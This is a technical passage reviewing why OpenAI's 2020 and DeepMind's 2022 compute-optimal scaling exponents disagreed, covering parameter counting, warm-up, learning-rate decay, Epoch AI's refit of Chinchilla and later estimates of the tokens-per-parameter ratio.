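For two years, DeepMind's explanation of OpenAI's high exponent was the only one published. Two teams tested it in June 2024. Porian and colleagues repeated OpenAI's experiment and removed its differences from DeepMind's one at a time. Pearce and Song assumed that DeepMind's formula was true and calculated the exponent that OpenAI's methods would have produced. Both teams concluded that OpenAI's way of counting parameters and compute mattered a great deal and that learning-rate decay mattered little.

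### Five versions of one experiment

Porian and colleagues trained Transformers of 16 sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. They used two datasets. OpenWebText2 has about 30 billion tokens and resembles the text OpenAI used. RefinedWeb has about 600 billion and resembles the web pages that made up roughly half of DeepMind's data. The twelve compute budgets ran from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, each double the one before. This is roughly OpenAI's range, but the largest budget is less than a hundredth of DeepMind's largest.

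The team estimated the best model size at each compute budget with a version of DeepMind's IsoFLOP method. They repeated each estimate many times with random noise added to the losses, to imitate the variation between runs, and gave less weight to budgets where the best size varied a lot.

The raw data from OpenAI's 2020 runs is not public, so *Practical Scaling Laws* uses Porian and colleagues' runs as a stand-in. Their reproduction used the newer Llama design, passages twice as long as OpenAI's and the AdamW optimizer, but it matched OpenAI's batch size, warm-up, decay and parameter count. With these settings it gave an exponent of 0.835 on RefinedWeb, not far from OpenAI's uncorrected 0.88. Porian's team then made the changes in this table one after another.

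| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's setup | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and AdamW's β2 tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

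Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except the last, which has no decay and so builds on the row with an exponent of 0.602. The last column gives the range of the best ratio across the budgets. As compute grows, the best ratio falls almost two-hundredfold with OpenAI's setup but hardly changes with the final setup.

The exponents from the two datasets differ by no more than 0.03 at every step, so a difference in text is unlikely to explain much of the original disagreement. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had reported an exponent of 0.578 for OpenWebText2 and attributed it to cleaner text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 from the same collection. They suspect that DeepSeek trained its models on some of the text more than once, because the collection is small for the compute DeepSeek used.

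### The missing output layer

OpenAI's compute count left out the output layer, a large matrix that the model multiplies by an internal vector to score every token in the vocabulary. The embedding table at the input needs almost no arithmetic, because the model only looks up one row per token. Porian and colleagues suggest that the two shared weights in OpenAI's models, so excluding the embedding table from the parameter count also excluded the output layer's compute.

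The omission matters far more for small models, because the output layer grows in proportion to the network's width while the rest of the network grows much faster:

| Parameters with output layer | Parameters without it | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 million | 0.33 million | 94% |
| 57 million | 33 million | 42% |
| 221 million | 179 million | 19% |
| 902 million | 826 million | 8% |

To see how this raises the exponent, suppose that the best model size and amount of text really grow at the same rate. From the smallest model in the table to the largest, size grows by a factor of 174, so text should too, and the exponent is 0.50. On OpenAI's count, size appears to grow by a factor of 2,500, while text still grows by a factor of 174. The same runs now give an exponent of log 2,500 / (log 2,500 + log 174), or 0.60.

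The undercount also makes small models appear to need less compute than they do. They can therefore train on more text than a given nominal compute budget should allow, which makes the best size at small budgets appear too small and raises the slope further. When Porian and colleagues counted the output layer, the exponent on RefinedWeb fell by 0.13.

Leaving out the attention operation, which had also worried Kaplan and colleagues, was harmless in this experiment. Attention adds between 10 and 21 percent to the compute of each of the 16 models, with no steady trend from small to large, so counting it multiplies every budget by nearly the same factor and leaves the slope almost unchanged.

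### A warm-up longer than the run

OpenAI's warm-up lasted 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens, which was a small part of a full-length run. But the allocation rule depends on models that stop early, and many of the best small runs ended before the warm-up was complete.

At the smallest compute budget in Porian and colleagues' experiment, even a model with 5.2 million parameters can process only about 400 million tokens. That is a quarter of the warm-up, so the model never trains at the intended learning rate. A still smaller model does better because it processes more tokens with the same compute and gets closer to the end of the warm-up. The measured best size is therefore too small at low budgets, but it is about right at high budgets, where the warm-up is a minor part of the run. This makes the fitted line of best size against compute too steep.

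Porian and colleagues point out a sign of this problem in OpenAI's paper, where the graph of the best number of updates shows values near or below 3,000 for many compute budgets. The long warm-up forced small runs to make more updates than they otherwise needed, which probably contributed to OpenAI's conclusion that the number of updates hardly needs to grow with compute.

Porian and colleagues set the warm-up to one token per parameter, or about 5 million tokens for the smallest model and 900 million for the largest. The exponent fell by another 0.10. The exact length was not critical. In a test with a 108-million-parameter model, warm-ups between one quarter and eight times this length gave losses within 0.02 nats of each other, and only a warm-up 16 times this length did clearly worse.

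### Decay, then tuning

In runs as short as these, OpenAI's cosine schedule amounted to a constant learning rate after warm-up. No budget in the experiment required more than about 10 billion tokens, and by that point a cosine curve planned for 131 billion has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent.

To test DeepMind's explanation, the team trained a separate run for each combination of model and budget, with the learning rate falling to 1 percent of its peak exactly at the end of the run. The best model sizes lay slightly closer to a straight line, and the exponent fell from 0.602 to 0.571, which left most of the gap to 0.50.

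The team then returned to a constant learning rate and tuned the other settings for each model size. OpenAI's fixed batch size of 524,288 tokens left the best small models with only a few hundred updates. This again hurt smaller models less, because they could make more updates with the same compute, so at low budgets it favoured models that were too small.

The team began tuning with 642 short runs on models of 5 to 221 million parameters and used them to derive rules for the batch size and learning rate. The smallest model used batches of about 41,000 tokens and a learning rate of 0.013, while the largest used batches of 1.3 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.0024. The team also had to change β2, the AdamW setting that controls how many past steps the optimizer averages over to estimate gradient size. Small batches give noisier gradients, so the average has to cover more steps. With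 β2 fixed at its usual 0.95, small batches did poorly and the trend across model sizes no longer held.

With these settings and no decay, the exponent was 0.497. When the team extended the fitted line to Chinchilla's compute budget, the predicted model size was within 15 percent of Chinchilla's.

Every tuning run used 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind recommends, so the chosen settings could have made that ratio look best. Porian and colleagues used losses from partway through the tuning runs to estimate what separate settings for each ratio would have achieved. The exponent changed by less than 0.032, and it moved away from OpenAI's value. This was only an estimate, but correcting a bias towards DeepMind's result should have moved the exponent towards OpenAI's value.

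### Why the fits gave no warning

The lines that gave the wrong exponents fit the data very well. On RefinedWeb, a straight line through the best model sizes explained 99.9 percent of the variation with OpenAI's setup, which gave an exponent of 0.835, and 99.7 percent with the final setup, which gave 0.497. Each flaw weakened smoothly as models grew, so it changed the line's slope without visibly bending it, and researchers could not have detected the error from how straight the line looked.

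OpenAI's law for the lowest loss at each compute budget could also look sound, because its errors had opposite effects on a graph of loss against compute. The long warm-up and large batches made the losses of small runs too high, and leaving out the output layer made their compute too low. Porian and colleagues found that the curves from their first and last setups nearly matched, though they thought this might be a coincidence. OpenAI's flaws therefore damaged its advice on dividing a budget much more than its prediction of the loss that budget would achieve.

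The drops in the table are not fixed shares of the error, because they depend on the order of the changes. Tuning lowered the exponent by 0.105, from 0.602, when it came last. With OpenAI's count and warm-up left in place, tuning lowered it by 0.118, from 0.835 to 0.717. The difference is small, but the effects of counting and warm-up also overlap, because both make the best size too small at low budgets.

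### Deriving OpenAI's exponent from DeepMind's formula

Pearce and Song needed no new training runs for their main result. They asked what a researcher would find if DeepMind's loss formula described every model exactly, but the researcher left out the embedding tables and studied models as small as OpenAI's. The derivation has four steps, in which N is the number of parameters outside the tables:

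1. Relate the two counts. If depth grows in proportion to width, the body of the network grows as width cubed, while the tables grow only as width. The tables therefore grow as the cube root of the body: N_total = N + ω × N^(1/3). The model dimensions listed in the Chinchilla paper give ω ≈ 47,500.
2. Put this into the loss formula. The model term becomes A/(N + ωN^(1/3))^α. The data term becomes B/(C/6N)^β, where C also leaves out the tables.
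3. Find the best N for each C by setting the derivative to zero. The result is not a power law, so the exponent changes with model size. For very small models it approaches β/(α/3 + β), and for very large ones β/(α + β).
4. Imitate OpenAI's study. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves for 20 models, from 790 to 1.58 billion parameters outside the tables, picked the lowest loss at each budget and fitted one straight line.

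The line had an exponent of 0.74 with DeepMind's published constants and 0.78 with Epoch AI's refitted ones, compared with OpenAI's 0.73. So even if model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate, the result would still have been roughly OpenAI's.

The next table shows how the exponent changes along the way. The values follow from Pearce and Song's formula with Epoch AI's constants.

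| Parameters outside the tables | Share of all parameters in the tables | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.78 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

For models with around a million parameters, leaving the embedding tables out of the parameter count makes the formula allocate nearly all extra compute to model size. The omission has little effect above a billion parameters. OpenAI's single exponent averaged over both ranges.

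The derivation applies DeepMind's formula to models far smaller than any it had been fitted to. DeepMind's smallest model had 44 million parameters in total, while the smallest simulated model has fewer than half a million, almost all of them in the tables. Pearce and Song therefore trained five small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters in total, on a collection of books. They tried four learning rates for each model, without decay, and used the best. From the same training runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the tables.

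These numbers match DeepMind's and OpenAI's surprisingly closely for such a small experiment. The largest of the five models is six times the size of the smallest, and they read passages of only 16 tokens. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens takes 0.8 million parameters at a width of 16, so the smallest model could have contained little besides its embedding table. The experiment shows that changing how parameters are counted can by itself shift the exponent by 0.25, but it is weaker evidence of how large the shift was among OpenAI's larger models.

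Pearce and Song also used the formula to explain a second difference. In OpenAI's uncorrected law, the best loss falls as compute to the power −0.057. In DeepMind's formula, the part of the loss above the irreducible floor falls with an exponent between −0.155 and −0.178. When Pearce and Song left out the embedding tables, used only small models and fitted a power law with no floor, their artificial curves gave exponents of −0.066 to −0.069, so most of this gap also came from how the two teams described similar behaviour.

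### Where the two accounts differ

Both teams found that OpenAI's way of counting parameters raised the exponent, that learning-rate decay was not needed to get about 0.50, and that the learning rate has to suit the model's size. In Pearce and Song's small experiment, using one learning rate for every model gave an exponent of 0.58 instead of 0.49.

The two papers differ on the warm-up, which Pearce and Song did not examine, and on which of OpenAI's two exponents they explain. Pearce and Song tried to explain the published 0.73, which OpenAI had already corrected for its batch size. Porian and colleagues started with the raw 0.88, then reproduced the corrected value as well. They criticize Pearce and Song for missing the warm-up, and say this is why Pearce and Song's reproduction comes out near 0.73 and not 0.88. Pearce and Song regard the two papers as complementary. They say they found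 the main cause from already public information, and that the other team's larger experiments added the secondary ones.

The accounts are in tension, though. If the count alone raises the exponent from 0.50 to at least 0.74, the warm-up is not needed to explain the corrected law. Yet Porian and colleagues needed both flaws to reach 0.717. Their published results do not include well-tuned models with a short warm-up and OpenAI's parameter count, which would be the most informative combination.

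Two studies from 2026 come close to that combination. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer Transformers on 100-token passages, using the same kind of learning-rate schedule throughout. When they excluded embedding parameters from the count, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.742. When they included them, the best model size and amount of training text grew at nearly the same rate. They conclude that the choice of which parameters to count is a major part of the discrepancy, but add that schedules might matter more in deeper networks.

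The match is looser than it appears from 0.742 alone. Barkeshli and colleagues obtained exponents of 0.742 for model size and 0.386 for text, which add up to 1.13 instead of 1. If both were scaled down to add up to 1, the exponent for model size would be 0.66.

Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, separated the input table from the output layer. Their networks are unusual, because the units inside them pass on only on-or-off signals, but the method was DeepMind's. They tuned the learning rate for each width and applied three counts to one set of runs:

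| Parameters counted | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Neither the input table nor the output layer | 0.748 |
| Output layer only | 0.624 |
| Both | 0.556 |

The output layer accounts for about two thirds of the shift. Saunders and colleagues prefer the full count and treat most of the distance from 0.50 as an artefact of counting. But looking up an input embedding takes almost no compute, so the middle row is the closest to Porian and colleagues' definition. Its exponent is still well above 0.50. The experiment had only four compute budgets, and the last exponent ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 depending on which one was left out.

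*(Mis)Fitting* fitted a DeepMind-style formula to the runs that Porian and colleagues released. The fit also changed substantially when N excluded the embedding parameters, and the difference grew at large scales. Excluding them only from the compute made little difference. This is consistent with Porian and colleagues' findings, because their method sorts the runs by compute from the start, while a formula fitted to N and D uses compute only at the end, to calculate the best split. The result suggests that a wrong N can distort a scaling law even when the compute is right.

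In these tests, the way parameters were counted is the best-supported cause of the published exponent of 0.73. Changing the counting method changed the exponent in every experiment that tried it, across four kinds of network. The evidence for the warm-up comes from one team, but the team found the same effect on two datasets, and the arithmetic of runs that end during their warm-up is hard to dispute. The oversized batches mattered mainly for the raw exponent of 0.88, since Kaplan and colleagues had already corrected for them in the 0.73.

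### DeepMind's explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues had argued that a badly matched learning-rate schedule made short runs look worse than they were, and that this led OpenAI to underestimate the value of more training text. The first claim is true. In Porian and colleagues' experiment, adding a properly matched learning-rate decay clearly lowered the loss, and the benefit grew with compute. At the largest budgets, it was the only one of their training changes that still helped much.

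But decay helped the competing models at each budget by similar amounts, so the best split barely changed. Decay moved the exponent by 0.031 on RefinedWeb and by 0.029 on OpenWebText2, where the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. When extrapolated from the experiment's largest budget to Chinchilla's, a difference of 0.031 changes the recommended model size by a factor of 1.4, while the full difference between 0.835 and 0.497 changes it by a factor of 30.

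Pearce and Song also tested DeepMind's explanation on their small models. When they used one learning-rate decay schedule per model, as OpenAI had, the exponent was 0.46. When they trained each model for six different lengths and matched the decay to each length, as DeepMind had, it was 0.49. If DeepMind's explanation were right, the exponent should have fallen between the first setup and the second, but it rose slightly. It was also 0.49 with a constant learning rate.

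DeepMind's explanation is more accurate if the learning-rate schedule is taken to include the warm-up, which did distort the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues never said outright that they meant only the decay. Porian and colleagues considered this broader reading but rejected it, because the experiment that DeepMind cited varied the decay and kept the warm-up fixed, and because later papers treated the claim as being about decay. DeepMind's other reason, that OpenAI's models were too small, has held up well. The output layer, the warm-up and the batch size affected the results because the models were small.

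*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) mostly supports the distinction between the loss and the exponent. It compared a constant learning rate with several schedules. The schedules lowered the loss by 30 to 60 percent, but the exponent for data stayed within 0.03 of one third. The exception was a schedule that decays to zero from a peak rate that can grow without limit, which large networks could not tolerate. The result covers only one of the two exponents that determine the best split.

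*Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which studies neural networks for physics, reports that a constant learning rate led to significantly worse scaling than a cosine decay, and contrasts this with the results for language models. The finding concerns how fast performance improves with compute, and does not show that the best model size changes. Still, decay could affect allocation in other fields, or at budgets far above 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, where Porian and colleagues did not test it.

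The old explanation, based on learning-rate decay, is still in use. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) cites DeepMind's consistent decay as an important difference from OpenAI's study, one that led to different compute-optimal scaling. It repeats its own experiments with a cosine decay to rule out the problem. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) instead attributes the discrepancy to the compute count, warm-up and tuning, as Porian and colleagues do.

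### How larger runs hide the flaws

Porian and colleagues note, as a limitation of their study, that all three flaws matter less as models grow. The output layer becomes a negligible part of the network, a fixed-length warm-up becomes a small part of the run, and large models are less sensitive to the exact batch size and learning rate. At low budgets, shortening the warm-up and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats, but neither made a significant difference at the highest budgets.

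OpenAI's warm-up would have taken up a quickly shrinking share of the run as DeepMind's compute budgets grew. At the smallest budget, 6 × 10^18 FLOP, the 2022 law gives a model of about 220 million parameters trained on 4.5 billion tokens, and the warm-up would have taken up 35 percent of the run. At the largest, 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the best run has about 5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and the share would have been less than 2 percent. Pearce and Song's formula gives a local exponent of 0.52 at that size if the embedding tables are left out of the parameter count.

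A laboratory that used all of OpenAI's methods on models of several billion parameters would therefore have measured an exponent much closer to 0.50, without learning what was wrong with the earlier measurement. This is roughly what happened at DeepMind. It counted the embedding tables and matched its schedules to its runs, but its models were so large that the main flaws would have had a limited effect anyway, so its researchers could get the exponent right and still name the wrong cause of the earlier error.

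OpenAI's follow-up study of images, video and mathematics kept the 2020 study's warm-up and method of counting compute but tuned some settings for its smaller models. When Porian and colleagues used that combination in their own experiment, they got a scaling exponent of 0.717, within the follow-up study's range of 0.64 to 0.75.

Researchers could find the right exponent with larger runs or with better-controlled small ones. Porian and colleagues predicted Chinchilla's size to within 15 percent from compute budgets at least 23,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. Unlike researchers in 2020, they knew which exponent they were trying to reach and could keep looking for flaws until they reached it. A researcher without that target might have stopped after counting the output layer, when the exponent was 0.706 and the fit was already nearly perfect.

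## Refits and newer experiments on the 2022 ratio

Porian and colleagues knew which exponent to aim for because DeepMind had published it. If DeepMind's exponent had also been wrong, one faulty rule would have replaced another after 26 months. People use "Chinchilla law" to mean three different claims: that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, that the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, and that developers should train at that ratio. Later evidence supports equal growth well, but it suggests that the ratio of 20 depends on the data and training methods used. Most developers also have good reason to train on far more text than that ratio prescribes.

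### Epoch AI's refit

DeepMind's fitted formula had recommended 40 billion parameters for Gopher's budget, while its other two estimates gave 63 and 67 billion. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tried to reproduce the formula. They did not have DeepMind's raw losses, so they recovered them from a scatter plot in the paper:

1. They converted the plot to SVG, a file format that records the position and colour of every point.
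2. They used the axis labels to turn each position into a model size and an amount of compute.
3. They matched each point's colour to the plot's colour scale, which ran from a loss of 2 to a loss of 5.

The scale had only 256 colours, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01 nats. The team recovered 245 of DeepMind's 400 or more runs, then dropped five that had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. For unknown reasons, the losses of those five were up to 70 percent higher than those of other models with similar compute.

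The team then fitted DeepMind's formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the remaining 240 runs, with the same measure of error.

| Constant | DeepMind | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Allocation exponent | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The irreducible loss E and the data exponent β changed by far more than chance would explain. The coefficient B rose fivefold, but its standard error is so large that the value means little by itself.

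DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. It adjusted the constants step by step to reduce the error across all the runs, but DeepMind had given it the average error per run instead of the sum. The average is hundreds of times smaller, so the remaining improvements fell below the program's stopping threshold. A lead author on the Chinchilla paper confirmed this after Epoch AI published the first version of its analysis.

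The same fault produced DeepMind's narrow range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, because each repeat of the fit stopped close to its starting values and gave nearly the same answer. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and their own range is about 50 times wider.

For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the best model size under the new constants follows from the solution for N_opt given earlier:

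1. G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) = (167.6/762.9)^1.40 ≈ 0.12
2. (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) = (9.6 × 10^22)^0.513 ≈ 6.0 × 10^11
3. N_opt = 0.12 × 6.0 × 10^11 ≈ 72 billion parameters

The matching amount of text is 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter. The refit therefore agrees with DeepMind's other two estimates and comes very close to Chinchilla itself. The next table compares the losses that the two sets of constants predict.

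| Parameters and tokens | Model term, refit | Data term, refit | Loss, refit | Loss, DeepMind's constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher: 280 billion, 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| DeepMind's fitted best: 40 billion, 2.4 trillion | 0.099 | 0.062 | 1.978 | 1.918 |

Under the refit, moving from Gopher's split to Chinchilla's lowers the loss by 0.026 nats, a little over half of the 0.046 calculated from DeepMind's constants. A developer who had followed the faulty formula and trained the 40-billion-parameter model would have raised the loss by only 0.004 nats.

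The error mattered more for forecasts made with the formula. Besiroglu and colleagues list several works that relied on the old constants, including some of Epoch AI's own forecasts, a study of how the cost of running a model should affect its size, and a widely read post by nostalgebraist on running out of training text. DeepMind's fit implied about 60 tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget and more at larger ones, so it overestimated how much text future models would need.

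The refit's exponent is about 12 standard errors from OpenAI's 0.73. The refit is weaker evidence against 0.57, which readers could have derived from OpenAI's equation for overfitting. With the five discarded runs restored, Besiroglu and colleagues got an α of 0.345 and a β of 0.452. Their table still lists an allocation exponent of 0.512, but those two values give 0.452/(0.345 + 0.452) ≈ 0.57. Czech and colleagues also got 0.56 to 0.57 when they tested their own software on 217 of the recovered runs, all below 10^21 FLOP. The fitted exponent thus depends on a handful of odd runs, and favoring 0.50 over 0.57 requires other evidence.

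### Equal growth in other laboratories' runs

Other laboratories have since measured the exponent on their own models, and Czech and colleagues collected many of the published values. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), one of the newest sweeps, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues trained 1,308 models at budgets from 5 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The table covers Transformers trained on text. Its model-size exponents for Llama 3 (Meta's 2024 model family) and *Compute Optimal Tokenization* are converted from published exponents for data.

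| Runs | Method | Allocation exponent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind 2022, refitted | Formula | 0.513 |
| DeepSeek 2024, early in-house text | IsoFLOP curves | 0.450 |
| DeepSeek 2024, later in-house text | IsoFLOP curves | 0.524 |
| DeepSeek 2024, OpenWebText2 | IsoFLOP curves | 0.578 |
| Llama 3, 2024 | IsoFLOP curves | 0.463 |
| Transformers in a 2025 comparison with xLSTM, a recurrent network | IsoFLOP curves | 0.575 |
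| OLMo, Allen Institute for AI, 2025 | Formula | 0.458 |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2026 | IsoFLOP curves | 0.525 |

These values average 0.51, and none is close to 0.73, but their differences matter over a long extrapolation. If compute grows a thousandfold, the number of tokens per parameter doubles with an exponent of 0.45 and falls to about a third with an exponent of 0.578.

DeepSeek attributed the differences among its three values to text quality. It argued that a model learns more from each token of cleaner text, so more of any extra compute should go into parameters. The evidence for this is thin. Porian and colleagues did not reproduce the high value for OpenWebText2, and outsiders cannot check the remaining evidence, a rise from 0.450 to 0.524 between two versions of DeepSeek's private dataset.

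Some of the spread probably comes from the IsoFLOP method. To draw one of these curves, a researcher must choose a range of model sizes before knowing which size is best. If the middle of the range misses the best size by the same factor at every budget, the fitted minimum shifts by a constant factor and the slope stays the same, but if the error grows or shrinks as the budget rises, the slope changes too. Czech and colleagues found visible signs of this drift in the published curves of DeepMind, DeepSeek and Meta.

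They measured the effect for Llama 3 by recovering Meta's results from a figure, as Epoch AI had done with DeepMind's. Fitting parabolas to the recovered points reproduced Meta's published exponent. Fitting the three-term formula to the same points gave nearly equal values of α and β, which imply an allocation exponent of about 0.49 instead of 0.463. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the parabolas gave an optimal amount of training text about 60 percent larger than the formula did. Because compute is fixed, the corresponding model is 1.6 times smaller and the ratio of tokens to parameters is 2.6 times higher.

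When Czech and colleagues removed the badly centred points and the budgets whose curves were almost flat, the two methods agreed. They estimated that the original discrepancy would waste 6.5 percent of the compute, or about $1.4 million. Because the loss changes so little near the best split, an error of 2.6 times in the recommended ratio wastes fairly little compute, and the ratio is hard to measure.

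Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether errors in the parameter counts could have produced DeepMind's result. They altered the counts of all 50 models in several ways and repeated Epoch AI's fit each time. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio but not its trend. Random errors mainly made the estimate less certain. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters changed the trend, because it distorts the counts of small models most.

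At the extremes of that test, they subtracted or added about 40 million parameters, nearly as many as the smallest model had. The value of α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481, while β stayed roughly constant. With β at 0.366, the allocation exponent would be 0.65 after the subtraction and 0.43 after the addition. The subtraction resembles OpenAI's omission of the embedding tables, and it brings the exponent from DeepMind's own data most of the way to OpenAI's. The real ambiguity in DeepMind's counts was at most 15 percent and had no such effect.

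The choice of training runs matters as much as their number. Many later studies trained every model at the same few ratios of tokens to parameters. If the token count D is always 20 times the parameter count N, the model term and the data term shrink together, and when α and β are nearly equal, the fit cannot separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* provides a test for this problem that researchers can apply before training. It compares the spread of the planned ratios with the minimum needed to separate the two terms.

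DeepMind's runs covered 151 ratios, from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, and had more than five times the required spread. Thirteen of 24 published designs failed, including the 2024 sweep for MiniCPM, a family of small Chinese models. That sweep used six ratios between 10 and 60 and had less than a third of the required spread. A design that fails gives a poor estimate of the balance between model size and data, though its fit may still predict the loss well for models trained at similar ratios. By this criterion, DeepMind's 2022 experiment was better designed than most later work.

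### Why the ratio varies more than the exponent

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, offer a theoretical reason to expect equal growth. They argue that the basic design of a Transformer fixes the exponents:

- As a model's predictions become more confident, the signals it learns from weaken. The loss added by limited training therefore falls as D^(−1/3).
- The loss added by a network's limited width falls in proportion to 1/width, because a wider network can keep more concepts apart. The loss added by limited depth falls as 1/depth, because more layers average out one another's errors.
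- The number of parameters grows as width² × depth. In a network of fixed proportions, width and depth each grow as N^(1/3), so the loss added by limited size falls as N^(−1/3).

With both exponents at one third, the allocation exponent is exactly 0.50. The best ratio comes from the constants in front of the two terms:

D/N = (c_D/c_N)^3

where c_D belongs to the data term and c_N to the model term. The cube makes the ratio very sensitive. A change of data or training method that raises c_D by 10 percent raises the best ratio by 33 percent, from 20 to about 27. Two laboratories can therefore agree on equal growth and still disagree about the number 20.

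The theory fits both the runs recovered from DeepMind's figure and Farseer, a separate collection of 404 runs. When Liu and Gore grouped the runs by compute, the model size with the lowest loss in each group grew roughly as C^0.50 in both collections. Their fits to the full formula are weaker evidence, because Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at the theoretical values and left out DeepMind runs with very little text. The refitted values of α and β, 0.348 and 0.366, are within two standard errors of one third.

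The ratio varies partly because developers split text into tokens differently. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained most of their models with a design that let them set the average number of bytes per token. They varied this average from 1 to 12 and found the best model size for each setting. The best number of tokens per parameter changed with the setting, but the best number of bytes per parameter stayed near 60.

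| Way of dividing text | Bytes per token | Tokens per parameter at 60 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 1.01 | 59 |
| Llama 3's tokenizer | 4.57 | 13 |
| SuperBPE, with tokens that can span several words | 6.16 | 10 |

Limisiewicz and colleagues got similar results from 320 models with ordinary tokenizers. They left the embedding tables out of the parameter count, so these ratios are not directly comparable with DeepMind's 20. They also used one learning rate and one batch size for every model, and Porian and colleagues had found that such fixed settings can distort the estimate of the best size, at least in small models. The comparison between tokenizers is probably more reliable than the exact figure of 60, since every tokenizer was tested with the same settings.

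Videau and colleagues question the form of the equation itself. In the three-term sum, extra text helps small and large models equally, but they found that larger models gain more from it. On the Farseer runs, the sum fits well when N and D are balanced but is off by several percent when one is large and the other small.

Fitting their modified formula also changes the constants that determine the best split between parameters and training tokens. They calculate that the ratios from the two formulas differ a hundredfold at the compute of the largest current models. If so, 20 tokens per parameter would be a poor guide at that scale, even if it was right for Chinchilla.

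The evidence on very large models is mixed. Videau and colleagues trained 134 models and used them to predict three larger ones at about 10^22 FLOP. The average error was 5.2 percent with DeepMind's formula and 0.7 percent with theirs. On seven large models from Farseer, the errors were almost the same, at 2.5 and 2.3 percent. Liu and Gore, who also used Farseer's runs, regard interactions between N and D as minor corrections that matter less for large, well-trained models. Neither team tested its formula anywhere near 10^25 FLOP.

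At Chinchilla's own scale, later estimates are closer to 20 tokens per parameter. Porian and colleagues' tuned runs gave 14 to 16, and Epoch AI's refit gives 18 for Gopher's compute budget. But the refit becomes less certain the further it is extrapolated, and for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more it is consistent with ratios from 4 to 40.

### Training past the compute-optimal point

Most developers now train small models on far more text than any of these estimates recommends, because a smaller model saves money every time someone runs it, and extra training can make up for its size. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) also counted the compute used to run a model that attempts each problem several times. With a fixed amount of compute for answering, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts, and the best ratio rose far above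 20 training tokens per parameter. They confirmed the prediction with models of under a billion parameters. However, Czech and colleagues note that developers still often train the largest models near the compute-optimal split. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, judging by its training compute. Researchers now use the ratio of 20 mainly as a standard setting for experiments, such as the comparison of optimizers in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*.

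## What model reports, dates and participants' accounts show about the two years

Between May 2020 and early 2022, developers presented five prominent language models with more than 100 billion parameters and the standard dense design, in which every parameter helps process every token. All five trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues compiled the sizes and token counts in the next table. Compute is 6 × N × D, except for Gopher, where it is DeepMind's count.

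| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10^23 | May 2020 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.8 × 10^23 | December 2021 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 | Announced 2021, full report January 2022 |
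| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10^23 | Report in 2022 |

Some of these models were trained long before they were published. According to *Scaling Language Models*, DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours, about 38 days, in November and December 2020. DeepMind presented the model a year later. It must therefore have chosen Gopher's size by the autumn of 2020, about six months after GPT-3 appeared and ten months after the 2020 law.

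### How developers applied the 2020 law

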